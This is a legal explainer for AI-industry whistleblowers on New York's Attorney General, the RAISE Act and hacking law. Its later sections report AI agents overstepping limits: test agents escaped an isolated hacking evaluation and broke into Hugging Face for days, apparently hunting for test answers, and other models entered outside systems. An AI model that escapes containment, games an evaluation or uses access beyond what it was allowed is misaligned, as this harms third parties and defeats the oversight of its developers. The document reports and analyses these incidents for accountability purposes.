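Tor protects a complaint only after it leaves the computer, so monitoring software on a company laptop can still record the text as the worker types it. Outten & Golden, an employment law firm, warns that AI makes it much easier for employers to go through every email, keystroke and website visit. A worker can avoid much of this monitoring by using her own equipment, so the firm is too pessimistic when it says a whistleblower can do nothing about it. Whistleblower Aid recommends a personal laptop and a Wi-Fi network with no link to the user or the employer, such as one at a coffee shop in another neighborhood. A personal phone may not be safe if the company has installed software on it. AIWI offers digital security checklists for people inside AI companies.

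Files can also reveal a worker's identity. Many contain metadata, which is hidden information about the file. A text document may store its author's name and the times of edits, and a photograph may store the phone model and where it was taken. Metadata is inside the file, so Tor does not remove it. Companies can also log who opens a document, or give each reader a slightly different copy. For these reasons too, describing a document to investigators is usually safer than sending them a copy.

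The facts in a complaint can reveal who filed it. When the portal opened, Cadwalader predicted that it might attract fewer new complaints than expected, because people close to the wrongdoing could often work out who had supplied the information. For example, if four people attended the meeting where managers decided to ignore a failed safety test, and James's investigators demand the minutes, the company can narrow its suspects to those four. If one of them had already warned a supervisor, as Section 740 usually requires, the company may conclude that person filed the complaint.

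The worker can reduce this risk by telling investigators, through the portal's messages, which facts only a few people know. She could suggest that they ask for all the safety tests from that year instead of the minutes of one meeting. They do not have to agree, and a broad request may produce more documents than they want, but they cannot consider the problem unless somebody explains it.

A lawsuit by James against the company creates further risks, because the company's lawyers can ask her office for relevant documents, including the complaint. New York courts recognize a public interest privilege, which lets the government withhold confidential communications to officials when disclosure would harm the public interest. But the state's highest court said in *Cirale v. 80 Pine Street Corp.* (1974) that an agency claiming the privilege must support its claim with specifics. A judge might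 therefore order the office to hand over a complaint, perhaps with some details removed.

A worker who testifies for the state gives up her secrecy. So does one who sues over retaliation.

### Could the company request the complaint as a public record?

Anyone, including the company named in a complaint, can ask a state agency for its records under New York's Freedom of Information Law (Article 6 of the Public Officers Law). The law has several exemptions that James's office could use to protect a worker.

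| The office may withhold | How this could help a worker | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Information whose release would be an unwarranted invasion of personal privacy | The office can remove her name and other identifying details | It may have to release the rest of the complaint |
| Law enforcement records whose release would interfere with an investigation or court case | The office can withhold the complaint while it investigates | The argument is much weaker once the case is over |
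| Law enforcement records that would identify a confidential source or reveal confidential information relating to a criminal investigation | The office can withhold anything that points to her | A company could argue that this covers only criminal investigations, and most of James's are civil |
| Records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety | It helps if she faces threats of violence | The risk of losing a job does not count |

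These exemptions allow the office to refuse a request but do not generally require it to. If the company challenges a refusal in court, the office has to justify it. A worker who gives her name should ask for confidentiality in the complaint itself and explain which details would identify her, because that would help the office argue later that she was a confidential source.

A worker who files anonymously faces less risk from a records request, because the complaint contains no name to release. Her description of events could still identify her if the office disclosed it without removing enough detail.

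### What the office promises after a complaint

*New York Attorney General Calls for Crypto Whistleblowers to Come Forward* (Schweller, 2022) quotes the portal's page as it read in 2022: "We take special care to protect whistleblowers." The quoted passage also welcomes tips and calls whistleblowers essential to the office's work. It contains no promise to investigate every complaint, reply by a certain date or tell the sender what happened.

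In 2025 James's office launched an online form for reporting misconduct by federal immigration agents. That form tells users more directly than the AI form does that filing a complaint does not start a lawsuit, according to Migrant Insider's *New York AG Launches Online Portal to Report ICE Misconduct*. The same is true of a complaint about an AI company, since James decides whether to sue. Her investigators work for the state and are not the worker's own lawyers.

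A complaint about AI may pass through more than one team. The ASSET unit will enforce the RAISE Act and also help investigators elsewhere in the office, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A worker should therefore have less need to know which law a company has broken, but one who has given her name may want to ask who will see it.

There is little evidence about how often complaints lead to action. Maimin and McGee noted that when the portal opened, the office did not say whether it would monitor or report any increase in complaints. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, which covers the 2026 alert, gives no figures on use or results either. By contrast, the CFTC's chairman said in March 2022 that the agency had received more than 600 tips since October, many of them alleging cryptocurrency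 fraud. Without similar numbers from New York, an AI worker cannot estimate the chance that a complaint will lead to an investigation.

### The 2022 appeal to cryptocurrency workers

James had already used the portal to seek insiders in another technology industry. On 1 August 2022, she encouraged workers at cryptocurrency companies "who may have witnessed misconduct" to file whistleblower complaints, and asked investors who believed a company had deceived them to contact her office. The appeal followed the crash of the cryptocurrency Terra and turmoil at the lenders Celsius and Voyager, according to The Block's *New York AG seeks crypto whistleblowers and 'deceived' investors*.

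In January 2023, James sued Alex Mashinsky, a founder of Celsius, accusing him of defrauding investors. The lawsuit does not prove that her appeal for whistleblowers worked. She already had good reason to investigate Celsius, which had frozen customers' withdrawals and filed for bankruptcy before the appeal, and thousands of customers could describe what the company had told them.

The 2022 appeal only partly shows what AI workers can expect. It concerned fraud against investors, which James has strong powers to pursue, whereas an AI engineer may be reporting a danger that breaks no law. Cryptocurrency whistleblowers could also seek rewards by reporting to the CFTC or SEC, as Schweller noted, but no reward is available to that engineer. Insiders are probably more important in AI, though, because customers who would notice their money disappearing are unlikely to know that a developer ignored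 a failed safety test.

### Reporting an incident to DIGIT

DIGIT's channel for the public is narrower than James's portal, because it is only for critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm that has already happened. Under the RAISE Act's text, published by the New York State Senate, the reporting form must cover four points:

- the date of the incident
- why it qualifies as a critical safety incident
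- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model

The Department of Financial Services has said that the public can report incidents once the Act is in effect, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). This is separate from the online portal that DIGIT opened on 10 November 2026, which requires a login and is for large developers to register.

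DIGIT "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" reports from the public. Suppose a company tells DIGIT that a model briefly escaped its control and injured one person, while an engineer reports that managers had ignored two earlier warnings. DIGIT must review the company's report but would not have to review the engineer's, even if the company reported nothing and hers was the only report of the incident.

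Public reports matter because companies may not report every incident. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the Act gives some of those involved an incentive to avoid reporting, and they want the state to make reporting easier. They add that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may not be able to see when something goes wrong. An employee at a business using such a model could know about an incident before the developer does. Requiring DIGIT to read every public report would take staff time, and some reports would be mistaken or malicious, but a brief initial check would catch the serious ones.

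The Act does not specify whether a member of the public can report anonymously. It requires DIGIT to let large developers submit summaries of their internal risk assessments confidentially, but has no matching rule for people who report incidents. DIGIT must also restrict access to reports about the internal use of models. An employee's report might fall under that rule, which would limit who could read it but would not entitle her to withhold her name.

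California has gone further in practice. The state emergency services office (Cal OES) has a page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, that invites the public to report incidents confidentially under SB 53. DIGIT could also offer confidential reporting, or accept anonymous reports, without an amendment to the Act.

New York's Act gives incident reports more protection from public-records requests than portal complaints get. It exempts reports of critical safety incidents to DIGIT from the Freedom of Information Law entirely, while James's office has to rely on the law's general exemptions to withhold a complaint made through her portal. The Act's exemption may not cover a report of an event that turns out not to be a critical safety incident.

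DIGIT can share incident reports with other agencies and must consider sending them to James where appropriate, but it does not have to send them. A worker who wants James to act should therefore also complain through her portal. From 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The annual report would not have to include an incident known only from a public report that DIGIT never reviewed.

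Some alarming events will not qualify for DIGIT's channel. California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet their state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. New York's rules closely resemble California's. An employee who learns of a similar break-in that injured nobody should use James's portal, which accepts complaints about hacking whether or not the event counts as a critical safety incident.

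## When can the Attorney General sue over fraud or illegal business conduct?

James can sue a company that repeatedly or persistently deceives people or breaks the law in the course of business. A false public claim about safety testing could give her a case under several New York laws, even if nobody at the company meant to deceive. She would find it much harder to sue over careless AI development if the company hadn't misled anyone or broken a specific law. A ban on unfair business practices, in force since February 2026, helps her mainly when a product injures consumers.

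### What "repeated" and "persistent" mean

Section 63(12) covers "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" and "persistent fraud or illegality" in business. According to the text on Justia, "repeated" includes separate fraudulent or illegal acts as well as conduct that affects more than one person, and "persistent" includes continuing any such act. One false statement can therefore be enough if it reaches many customers or stays on a company's website for months, though a lie told once to one customer probably would not be.

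James must also show that the public has an interest in the case. She does not have to find a customer who has lost money, because the state has its own interest in an honest marketplace.

### Why she does not have to prove intent or reliance

In an ordinary fraud lawsuit, a victim generally has to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false and intended to deceive, and that the victim reasonably relied on it. Section 63(12) defines fraud more broadly to include "any deception, misrepresentation, concealment, suppression, false pretense, false promise".

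In *People v Trump*, James's case against the Trump Organization, appeals judge Moulton (2025) explains that the legislature modeled Section 63(12) on the Martin Act, a 1921 law against securities fraud, and in 1965 gave it almost the same definition of fraud. Neither law requires proof that the company intended to defraud anyone or that anyone relied on what it said. Section 63(12) describes only what the accused company does, so James can win even if the customer never believed the statement or should have checked it.

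The Attorney General does have to show that the conduct had "the capacity or tendency to deceive" or created an atmosphere conducive to fraud. Whether conduct could deceive depends partly on the audience. James wanted the judges to consider what would deceive a gullible person, but Moulton agreed with the defendants that they should consider what would deceive a sophisticated bank or insurer. Similarly, a hospital with its own technical staff might be harder to mislead than a teenager who subscribes to a chatbot.

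But even an expert buyer can be misled about facts that only the seller knows. The Trump Organization's financial statements listed Donald Trump's apartment as 30,000 square feet, when it was just under 11,000. A hospital's engineers could examine an AI model thoroughly and still not know whether its developer had run the tests it advertised.

### When the illegality comes from another law

James can also use Section 63(12) against a company that repeatedly breaks another law. She must then prove everything that law requires, which may include intent. At the Trump Organization trial, she relied on the state's criminal code, including its bans on falsifying business records and issuing false financial statements. Both require intent to defraud. She had to prove that intent only by the civil standard, and the judge could infer it from a pattern of misleading documents or a financial motive.

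Business records include computer data, so managers at an AI company could break the same law by logging safety tests that nobody ran. An engineer who knows which entries are false could help James's investigators by pointing them out. A wrong entry made without intent to defraud would not violate the criminal code, but the company might still have deceived a customer who received it.

The other law can also be federal. In *People v. World Interactive Gaming* (1999), a New York trial judge ruled for the attorney general against an online casino business that had violated federal as well as state gambling laws. James could use the CFAA in a similar way.

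### From a tip to a subpoena

James can issue subpoenas before and after she files a case, but a company can ask a judge to cancel them. In *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), New York's highest court required the office to show its authority, the relevance of the material it requests and some factual basis for investigating. A worker's tip can help provide that factual basis if it names the model, the missing test and the people who knew.

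Michael Cohen, a former Trump Organization executive, prompted the investigation of the company when he gave Congress three years of financial statements and testified that it had inflated the value of Trump's assets. James opened the investigation in March 2020 and went to court that August to enforce her subpoenas. Her staff reviewed millions of pages and interviewed more than 65 witnesses before she sued in 2022.

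Cohen had been convicted of lying to Congress, but Moulton observed that many investigations start with "just such a compromised, implicated, and knowledgeable insider". So an AI worker who helped write a misleading test report can still be a useful source, but should talk to a lawyer before admitting it.

These investigations can take years. In the case against Trump University, a business that sold real estate courses, the attorney general issued a subpoena in May 2011 and went to court in August 2013, according to *People v TEI* (2016).

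### What a judge can order

In a Section 63(12) case, a judge can stop the conduct, order restitution and damages, and sometimes cancel a company's business certificate. New York's highest court has also allowed disgorgement, which makes a company give up profits from its wrongdoing even if no victim lost money.

A permanent order to stop requires a reasonable likelihood that the violations will continue. The trial judge in the Trump case found that likelihood and extended an independent monitor's term for three years. He also required a compliance director and barred several executives from running New York companies, in most cases for two or three years. A judge could appoint a monitor to check that an AI developer was running the tests it advertised. That might do more for safety than a payment, which a large developer could treat as a business expense.

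### The Trump Organization ruling

The trial judge ordered the defendants to give up about $464 million, including interest. On 21 August 2025, five judges of the Appellate Division, First Department, canceled that award but left the findings of liability and the orders on business conduct in place. They wrote three opinions, and none had a majority.

| Judges | Did James have the power to sue? | What they wanted |
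|---|---|---|
| Moulton and Renwick | Yes | Uphold liability and the business restrictions, but cancel the award |
| Higgitt and Rosado | Yes | Hold a new, narrower trial because of the trial judge's errors |
| Friedman | No | Dismiss the case |

Higgitt and Rosado voted for the first outcome only so that the parties could appeal. Four of the five judges agreed that James could bring the case, but only two thought she had already proved it. The rule that she does not have to prove reliance does not depend on this divided ruling, because the same court had accepted it in the Trump University case in 2016.

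Moulton and Renwick considered the money award an excessive fine, which the US Constitution forbids. The money would have gone to the state, not to victims, and in their view James had not reasonably estimated how much of the defendants' profit came from the false statements. The profit from selling a hotel lease, for example, also reflected the defendants' experience in developing property.

An AI developer could likewise argue that customers paid for what its model could do, whether or not the company had tested it for biological risks. James would have a better claim to the profits from contracts in which the buyer had insisted on the tests. Evidence that a customer asked about testing before signing could therefore affect how much she recovers.

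Both sides have appealed to New York's highest court, as a February procedural order shows (New York Court of Appeals, *People etc. by Letitia James, etc. v Donald J. Trump*, 2026). In April, Trump asked the court to throw out the whole judgment (Berg, *Trump Asks NY's Top Court To Toss AG's 'Flawed' Fraud Case*, 2026). The appeal was still pending on 5 November, when Simpson reported on a brief supporting James (*17 State Attorneys General Urge NY Court to Uphold Business Fraud Suit*, 2026).

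Trump argues that his lenders and insurers were paid in full and never complained, and that the state has used Section 63(12) only against widespread harm to consumers. If the court agrees, James may be unable to sue over false safety claims made only to business customers who are happy with the product. Suits over false claims made to the general public should be less vulnerable to this argument.

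The 17 attorneys general respond that many states let them act against deception even when nobody directly involved complains. Their argument is particularly strong for AI safety, because a business whose chatbot works well has no reason to complain about a skipped test and may not learn of it until something goes wrong.

### Deceptive practices and false advertising

James can also use two consumer protection laws that do not require repeated or persistent conduct. Section 349 of the General Business Law bans deceptive business practices, and Section 350 bans false advertising.

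New York's highest court set the test for Section 349 in *Oswego Laborers* (1995). The conduct must be aimed at consumers and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that matters, but the company need not have intended to deceive. An advertisement for a chatbot subscription is clearly aimed at consumers, but a promise in a contract negotiated with one hospital usually is not, so James would have to rely on Section 63(12) to sue over it.

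A company has a complete defense if its conduct is subject to federal rules and complies with them, according to the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025). James can seek restitution for customers and an order to stop the conduct. She can also seek a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, which the New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023) says goes to the state.

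### The 2026 ban on unfair and abusive practices

Section 349 covered only deceptive practices until 17 February 2026, when the FAIR (Fostering Affordability and Integrity through Reasonable) Business Practices Act extended it to unfair and abusive ones. Lawmakers introduced the bill at James's request. Only the Attorney General can sue under the new provisions.

- **Unfair:** the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.
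- **Abusive:** the practice materially interferes with a person's ability to understand the terms of a product or service. A practice is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of a person's lack of understanding of the risks, inability to protect themselves or reasonable trust in the company.

The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 would have let James sue whether or not a practice was consumer-oriented. It also counted injuries to "a person or persons other than consumers". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) deleted both provisions. Hochul signed these amendments on 27 March, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026). The amendments also gave companies ten calendar days after notice, instead of five business days, to argue against a lawsuit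 before James files it. She can skip the notice when she needs an urgent order and finds that waiting would harm the public interest.

None of James's published examples of unfair or abusive conduct involves AI. They include car dealers who keep customers' photo IDs and nursing homes that sue the relatives of dead residents, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs New York FAIR Business Practices Act*. But lawyers expect the law to matter for AI. Skadden's *Businesses Beware* (2026) advises companies to review how they use AI and algorithms, and WilmerHale's *Governor Hochul Signs the New York FAIR Business Practices Act Into Law* (2026) notes that attorneys general in other states have considered when AI conduct could be unfair.

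### False statements to investors

The Martin Act lets James act against fraud in the sale of shares and other securities, including by bringing criminal charges. It can apply to a private start-up raising money as well as a publicly traded company.

James still has to prove that a false statement was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Her office failed to do so in a case accusing ExxonMobil of misleading investors about how the company accounted for the future costs of climate regulation. After a trial, the judge ruled in December 2019 that the office had not proved any material misstatement under the Martin Act or Section 63(12). He stressed that the case was about securities fraud, not climate change.

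An AI developer could use the same defense. Investors might care about a skipped safety test if it exposed the company to lawsuits or drove away a major customer. James would need evidence of such harm to the company, because a danger to the public does not necessarily affect the value of its shares.

### A company that says it tests every model

Suppose a developer has promised on its website for a year that "we test every model for biological risks before release". The company sells subscriptions to the public and licenses to hospitals, and it repeated the promise while selling shares to investors in New York. An engineer tells James that managers released two of the last five models without the test. No court ruling described above concerns an AI developer, so the table's conclusions about this example are inferences.

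| Law | James's argument | The company's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Section 63(12), fraud | The promise was false and could deceive many customers over a year | "Test" included a quick informal check, which the company did run |
| Section 63(12), illegality | The company repeatedly broke Sections 349 and 350, or falsified its test records | It broke neither consumer law, and any wrong entries in the records were honest mistakes |
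| Sections 349 and 350 | The promise would mislead a reasonable subscriber about the product's safety | Subscribers choose a chatbot for its abilities and price, not for its biological testing |
| FAIR Business Practices Act | The company took unreasonable advantage of customers' ignorance of the risks | Neither untested model exposed customers to a material risk |
| Martin Act | The company sold shares with a false statement | The missing tests would not have mattered to a reasonable investor |

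James's best claim is fraud under Section 63(12), because that section covers all three audiences and does not require her to prove that anyone relied on the promise. Claims under Sections 349 and 350 are nearly as strong for the public subscriptions. The FAIR Business Practices Act adds little because the promise was already deceptive.

The engineer can help most by explaining what the company means by "test". If an internal policy defines it as a two-week trial with outside biologists, the company cannot easily argue that an afternoon's check was enough. A dated copy of the public webpage would also help, and saving one does not involve taking confidential files. Sales staff may know which customers asked about the tests, and that information would help James show that the promise mattered.

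The penalty under the consumer laws is up to $5,000 per violation, so the total depends on how the judge counts violations. If the company has 30,000 subscribers in New York, the maximum is $150 million if the judge counts each subscriber, or $5,000 if the judge counts the webpage as one violation. The company could challenge a very large total as an excessive fine, using the reasoning from the Trump case.

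Texas has used consumer law against claims about an AI product's reliability. In September 2024, its attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarizing patients' records and advertised very low rates of serious errors. The state alleged that these rates were probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures. The settlement does not bind other courts, but it shows that an attorney general can act on a misleading claim about AI before anyone proves that a patient was harmed.

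From January 2027, the RAISE Act's ban on certain false statements will give James another possible claim against the largest developers.

### Careless development without a lie or a violation

If the company never promised to test its models and no law requires it to, releasing them untested does not in itself violate Section 63(12), even if the engineer is right that doing so is reckless. The Martin Act does not help either if nobody bought shares on the basis of a misleading statement.

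James could argue that the company's silence was deceptive, since Section 63(12) includes concealment in its definition of fraud. That argument is fairly strong if managers knew of a serious hazard and advertised the model as suitable for families. It is much weaker if the company made no safety claims and never looked for the hazard, because it would not have concealed a known danger or made a statement that was misleading without mention of the hazard.

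The ban on unfair practices does not require a false statement, so it is James's best option when a company's careless use of AI injures consumers. New York's definition of substantial injury follows federal law, which the FTC has applied to AI. In December 2023, the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards, such as accuracy tests. The system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. James could bring a similar case against a company whose untested chatbot encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves.

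The model that could help someone grow a dangerous pathogen is a worse fit. Most victims of an attack would be bystanders, not the developer's customers, and the March amendments deleted the words about injuries to people other than consumers. Hinshaw & Culbertson explain that lawmakers apparently meant those words to cover businesses and non-profits, but James could have argued that they covered bystanders too. The FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness also generally excludes speculative harm, so the developer would argue that nobody had used the model in an attack, and could add that its benefits to millions of customers outweighed the risk.

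James would have even more difficulty with a model that the company uses only internally, because no consumer is involved. If such a model broke into another company's computers, she would need to rely on hacking laws.

New York's attorney general can also sue over a public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers the health or safety of the community. But in *People v. Sturm, Ruger* (2003), the First Department dismissed a nuisance case against gun manufacturers, partly because criminals' misuse of the guns came between the lawful sales and the harm. An AI developer would make the same argument about a terrorist who misused its model. In 2021, lawmakers passed a nuisance law for the gun industry, which the attorney general can enforce, but they have not passed an equivalent for AI.

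If James only wants to investigate, she can use Section 63(8), a little-used provision that lets her inquire into matters of "public safety" with the governor's approval, even if she doesn't suspect a violation of law. She can subpoena witnesses and examine them under oath, and a witness who refuses to answer without reasonable cause commits a misdemeanor. It is also generally a misdemeanor for investigators or witnesses to disclose a witness's name or any information from the inquiry without permission from the governor or the attorney general. This secrecy could help protect an AI worker who testifies. James used this power in 2021 to investigate sexual harassment allegations against Governor Andrew Cuomo, and published a report. A similar inquiry into an AI developer could expose reckless practices and lead lawmakers to ban them.

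## What can she do about hacking and poor data security?

James can sue a company that repeatedly breaks into other people's computers, but she has to prove that someone at the company had the state of mind the hacking laws require. That is difficult when an AI agent breaks in without anyone telling it to. The SHIELD Act is easier for her to use because a company can violate the Act's security rules without meaning any harm. But the Act protects only New York residents' private information, so it may not apply if someone steals an AI model.

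### The federal and state hacking laws

The CFAA defines several crimes, and each requires the person to know or intend something different. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a Ballard Spahr legal alert, describes the main ones. Article 156 of New York's Penal Law defines similar crimes.

| Crime | What the person does | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA: obtaining information | Accesses a computer without authorization, or goes beyond it, and obtains information | Intends the access |
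| CFAA: fraud | Uses such access to further a fraud and obtain something of value | Acts knowingly and intends to defraud |
| CFAA: damage by code | Sends code or commands that damage a computer | Knows about the sending and intends the damage |
| CFAA: reckless damage | Accesses a computer without authorization and causes damage | Intends the access and is reckless about the damage |
| New York: unauthorized use of a computer | Uses or accesses a computer without permission, or causes someone's computer to be used | Acts knowingly |
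| New York: computer trespass | Does the same and reaches restricted material, or plans a felony | Knows about reaching the material, or intends the felony |
| New York: computer tampering | Does the same and alters or destroys data | Intends the alteration or destruction |

Under New York law, a person acts without authorization only if they know they lack permission or someone has told them so. The CFAA has no such definition, but the US Supreme Court narrowed its reach in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that people exceed their authorized access when they enter files that are off limits to them, not when they open permitted files for an improper purpose. An engineer who reads test results her job allows her to see and describes them to James is therefore not hacking her employer under the CFAA.

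### How James can use a federal criminal law

James cannot prosecute anyone under the CFAA, but she could bring a civil case under Section 63(12) based on repeated CFAA violations if she proved the required intent.

A company might object that the CFAA allows civil suits by people who suffer damage or loss from a violation, but not by state attorneys general. James would answer that she was suing under a state law that covers illegal acts of any kind. She would probably also accuse the company of violating New York's computer crime laws, so that her case did not depend on the federal law alone.

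New York could also be a victim of hacking. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other nonprofits against five AI companies, alleges that an AI agent got around a paywall to reach vote count data belonging to the State of Georgia. If an agent broke into a New York agency's computers, the state could sue under the CFAA, usually after showing at least $5,000 in losses within a year. But the CFAA does not allow suits over negligent software design, so a developer would try to describe the intrusion as a design mistake.

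### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack, with safeguards from its public products switched off. It meant to keep the test isolated from the internet, but about 700 agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, and said they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

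Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Hugging Face is based in New York City, so James's office might want to investigate an incident like this.

If a person had done this, it would plainly have been a crime. James would also have little trouble showing repetition, because the agents took thousands of separate actions and reached data belonging to several customers. She would have more trouble connecting the agents' conduct to a decision by someone at OpenAI.

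### Does a company intend what its agent does?

Hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026). No court had decided how to measure intent if an AI system caused the intrusion, according to Cohen and colleagues in August 2026. James would have to show that OpenAI itself accessed Hugging Face's computers and did so intentionally.

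A federal appeals court ruling from the same week helps determine who accessed the computers. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose web browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for the user. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA. The judges reasoned that only a person can "access" a computer under that law. They treated the assistant as a tool used by the customer, because the customer's browser communicated with Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did.

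OpenAI's agents ran in the company's own test, with no customer instructing them, and contacted Hugging Face without going through anyone's browser. If an agent is only a tool, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for its user. Ropes & Gray also expects that a court might rule differently when an agent contacts another company's servers directly. The Ninth Circuit said it was not creating a general rule for AI agents, and its decisions do not bind judges in New York.

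Intent is a bigger obstacle. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), most commentators thought CFAA violations were unlikely because the law requires intentional access and nobody at OpenAI had decided to break in. Cohen and colleagues are more willing to see a case because the CFAA also makes it a crime to cause damage recklessly. They argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world could be reckless.

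Their argument has a gap because that crime requires intentional unauthorized access, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. A company that carelessly let its agents escape might have been reckless about everything that followed without intending to enter Hugging Face's computers. It is also unclear how much damage there was, since copying data does not necessarily harm the computer that holds it.

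Cohen and colleagues also rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student who had released a self-spreading program onto the early internet. The program caused far more disruption than he wanted, but the court ruled that prosecutors did not have to prove he intended the damage. However, Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI told its agents to attack a test target, not Hugging Face. That difference limits how much the decision helps James.

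Her best argument would be that managers knew what was likely to happen. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three situations:

- **A direct instruction:** if someone tells an agent to hack, the agent is just an instrument and the person is responsible.
- **A vague instruction:** if someone gives a broad goal to an agent with strong hacking skills, the outcome may depend on how foreseeable the break-in was.
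- **A real surprise:** if nobody could have expected the break-in, criminal intent is very hard to prove.

The Hugging Face break-in seems to belong between the second and the third. OpenAI wanted its agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. Evidence of earlier warnings could therefore decide the case. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, judges treat someone as knowing a fact if that person believed it was very likely true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Recklessly failing to notice it is not enough.

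California's complaint, described below, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. Any case James brought would depend on whether the company ignored the signs or missed them. An employee who saw a manager dismiss an alert could supply evidence that the company ignored the signs, whereas if the alert sat unread in a log, the company only missed it. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, who approved it and what risks they considered. If those records exist, a worker can tell James's investigators to ask for them.

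On the public evidence, a CFAA claim over a developer's first break-in looks weak. A claim over a second would be much stronger, because managers who repeated the test without fixing the fault could hardly say they didn't expect the result. The Anthropic incidents that became public soon afterward are weaker cases than OpenAI's. Anthropic said its models had entered three organizations' systems because of a configuration error, and that it had told the models they had no internet access, which suggests that the staff who set up the tests believed this too.

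New York's computer crime laws would help James with one of her two problems. They cover a person who "causes" the use of a computer, which describes a company running an agent better than the CFAA's "accesses" does. She would still have to prove knowledge. In New York, a corporation can be guilty of conduct that a senior manager "recklessly tolerated", which might help her, but lawmakers wrote that rule for human employees and a judge might not extend it to software.

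Congress could settle the matter. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators", according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Mills also reported in October that nobody had brought criminal charges over the break-in, although an executive order in June had directed federal prosecutors to prioritize hacking that involves AI.

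### Other states' response

On 3 August, 15 Republican state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. New York and California did not sign. The attorneys general argued that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They demanded that the company preserve 11 categories of records and stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that the testing was safe.

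One category was any complaint or recommendation about testing safeguards, so the states expected to find warnings from OpenAI's own staff. They also told the company to make sure nobody suffered for protected whistleblowing. That demand warned OpenAI that officials were watching how it treated employees who spoke up, but it created no new legal protection. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena.

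The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology was the first to test a hacking law in court. Its suit of 29 September accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who knowingly "causes" unauthorized access. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group also cites a California law, in force since January, that stops defendants from arguing that their AI caused harm autonomously. The group alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. If that is true, it could be evidence of willful blindness rather than an accident. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

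The California law removes a defense, but the nonprofit must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The group must also show that the break-in injured it, and for that it relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing officials and the public. James would not have to show an injury of her own, because she sues for the state, but she could not use the California law on autonomous harm.

### California's lawsuit

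California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names a law against unfair competition and a law against public nuisances, not the CFAA. Bonta has two main arguments:

- **Deception:** OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, when it knew that its safeguards were inadequate and did not follow its own policies.
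- **Danger to the public:** OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, which exposed anyone with a computer connected to the internet to attack.

This approach largely avoids the question of whether OpenAI intended the break-in. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and foreseeability is easier to prove than intent. He wants the judge to order changes to the company's practices, make it give up profits and restore money to people who lost it. He is also seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

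OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Finding the same problem at other companies does not rebut the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people. But it may matter to a judge deciding whether OpenAI's testing fell below what the public could expect of a developer. No judge has ruled on either side's account.

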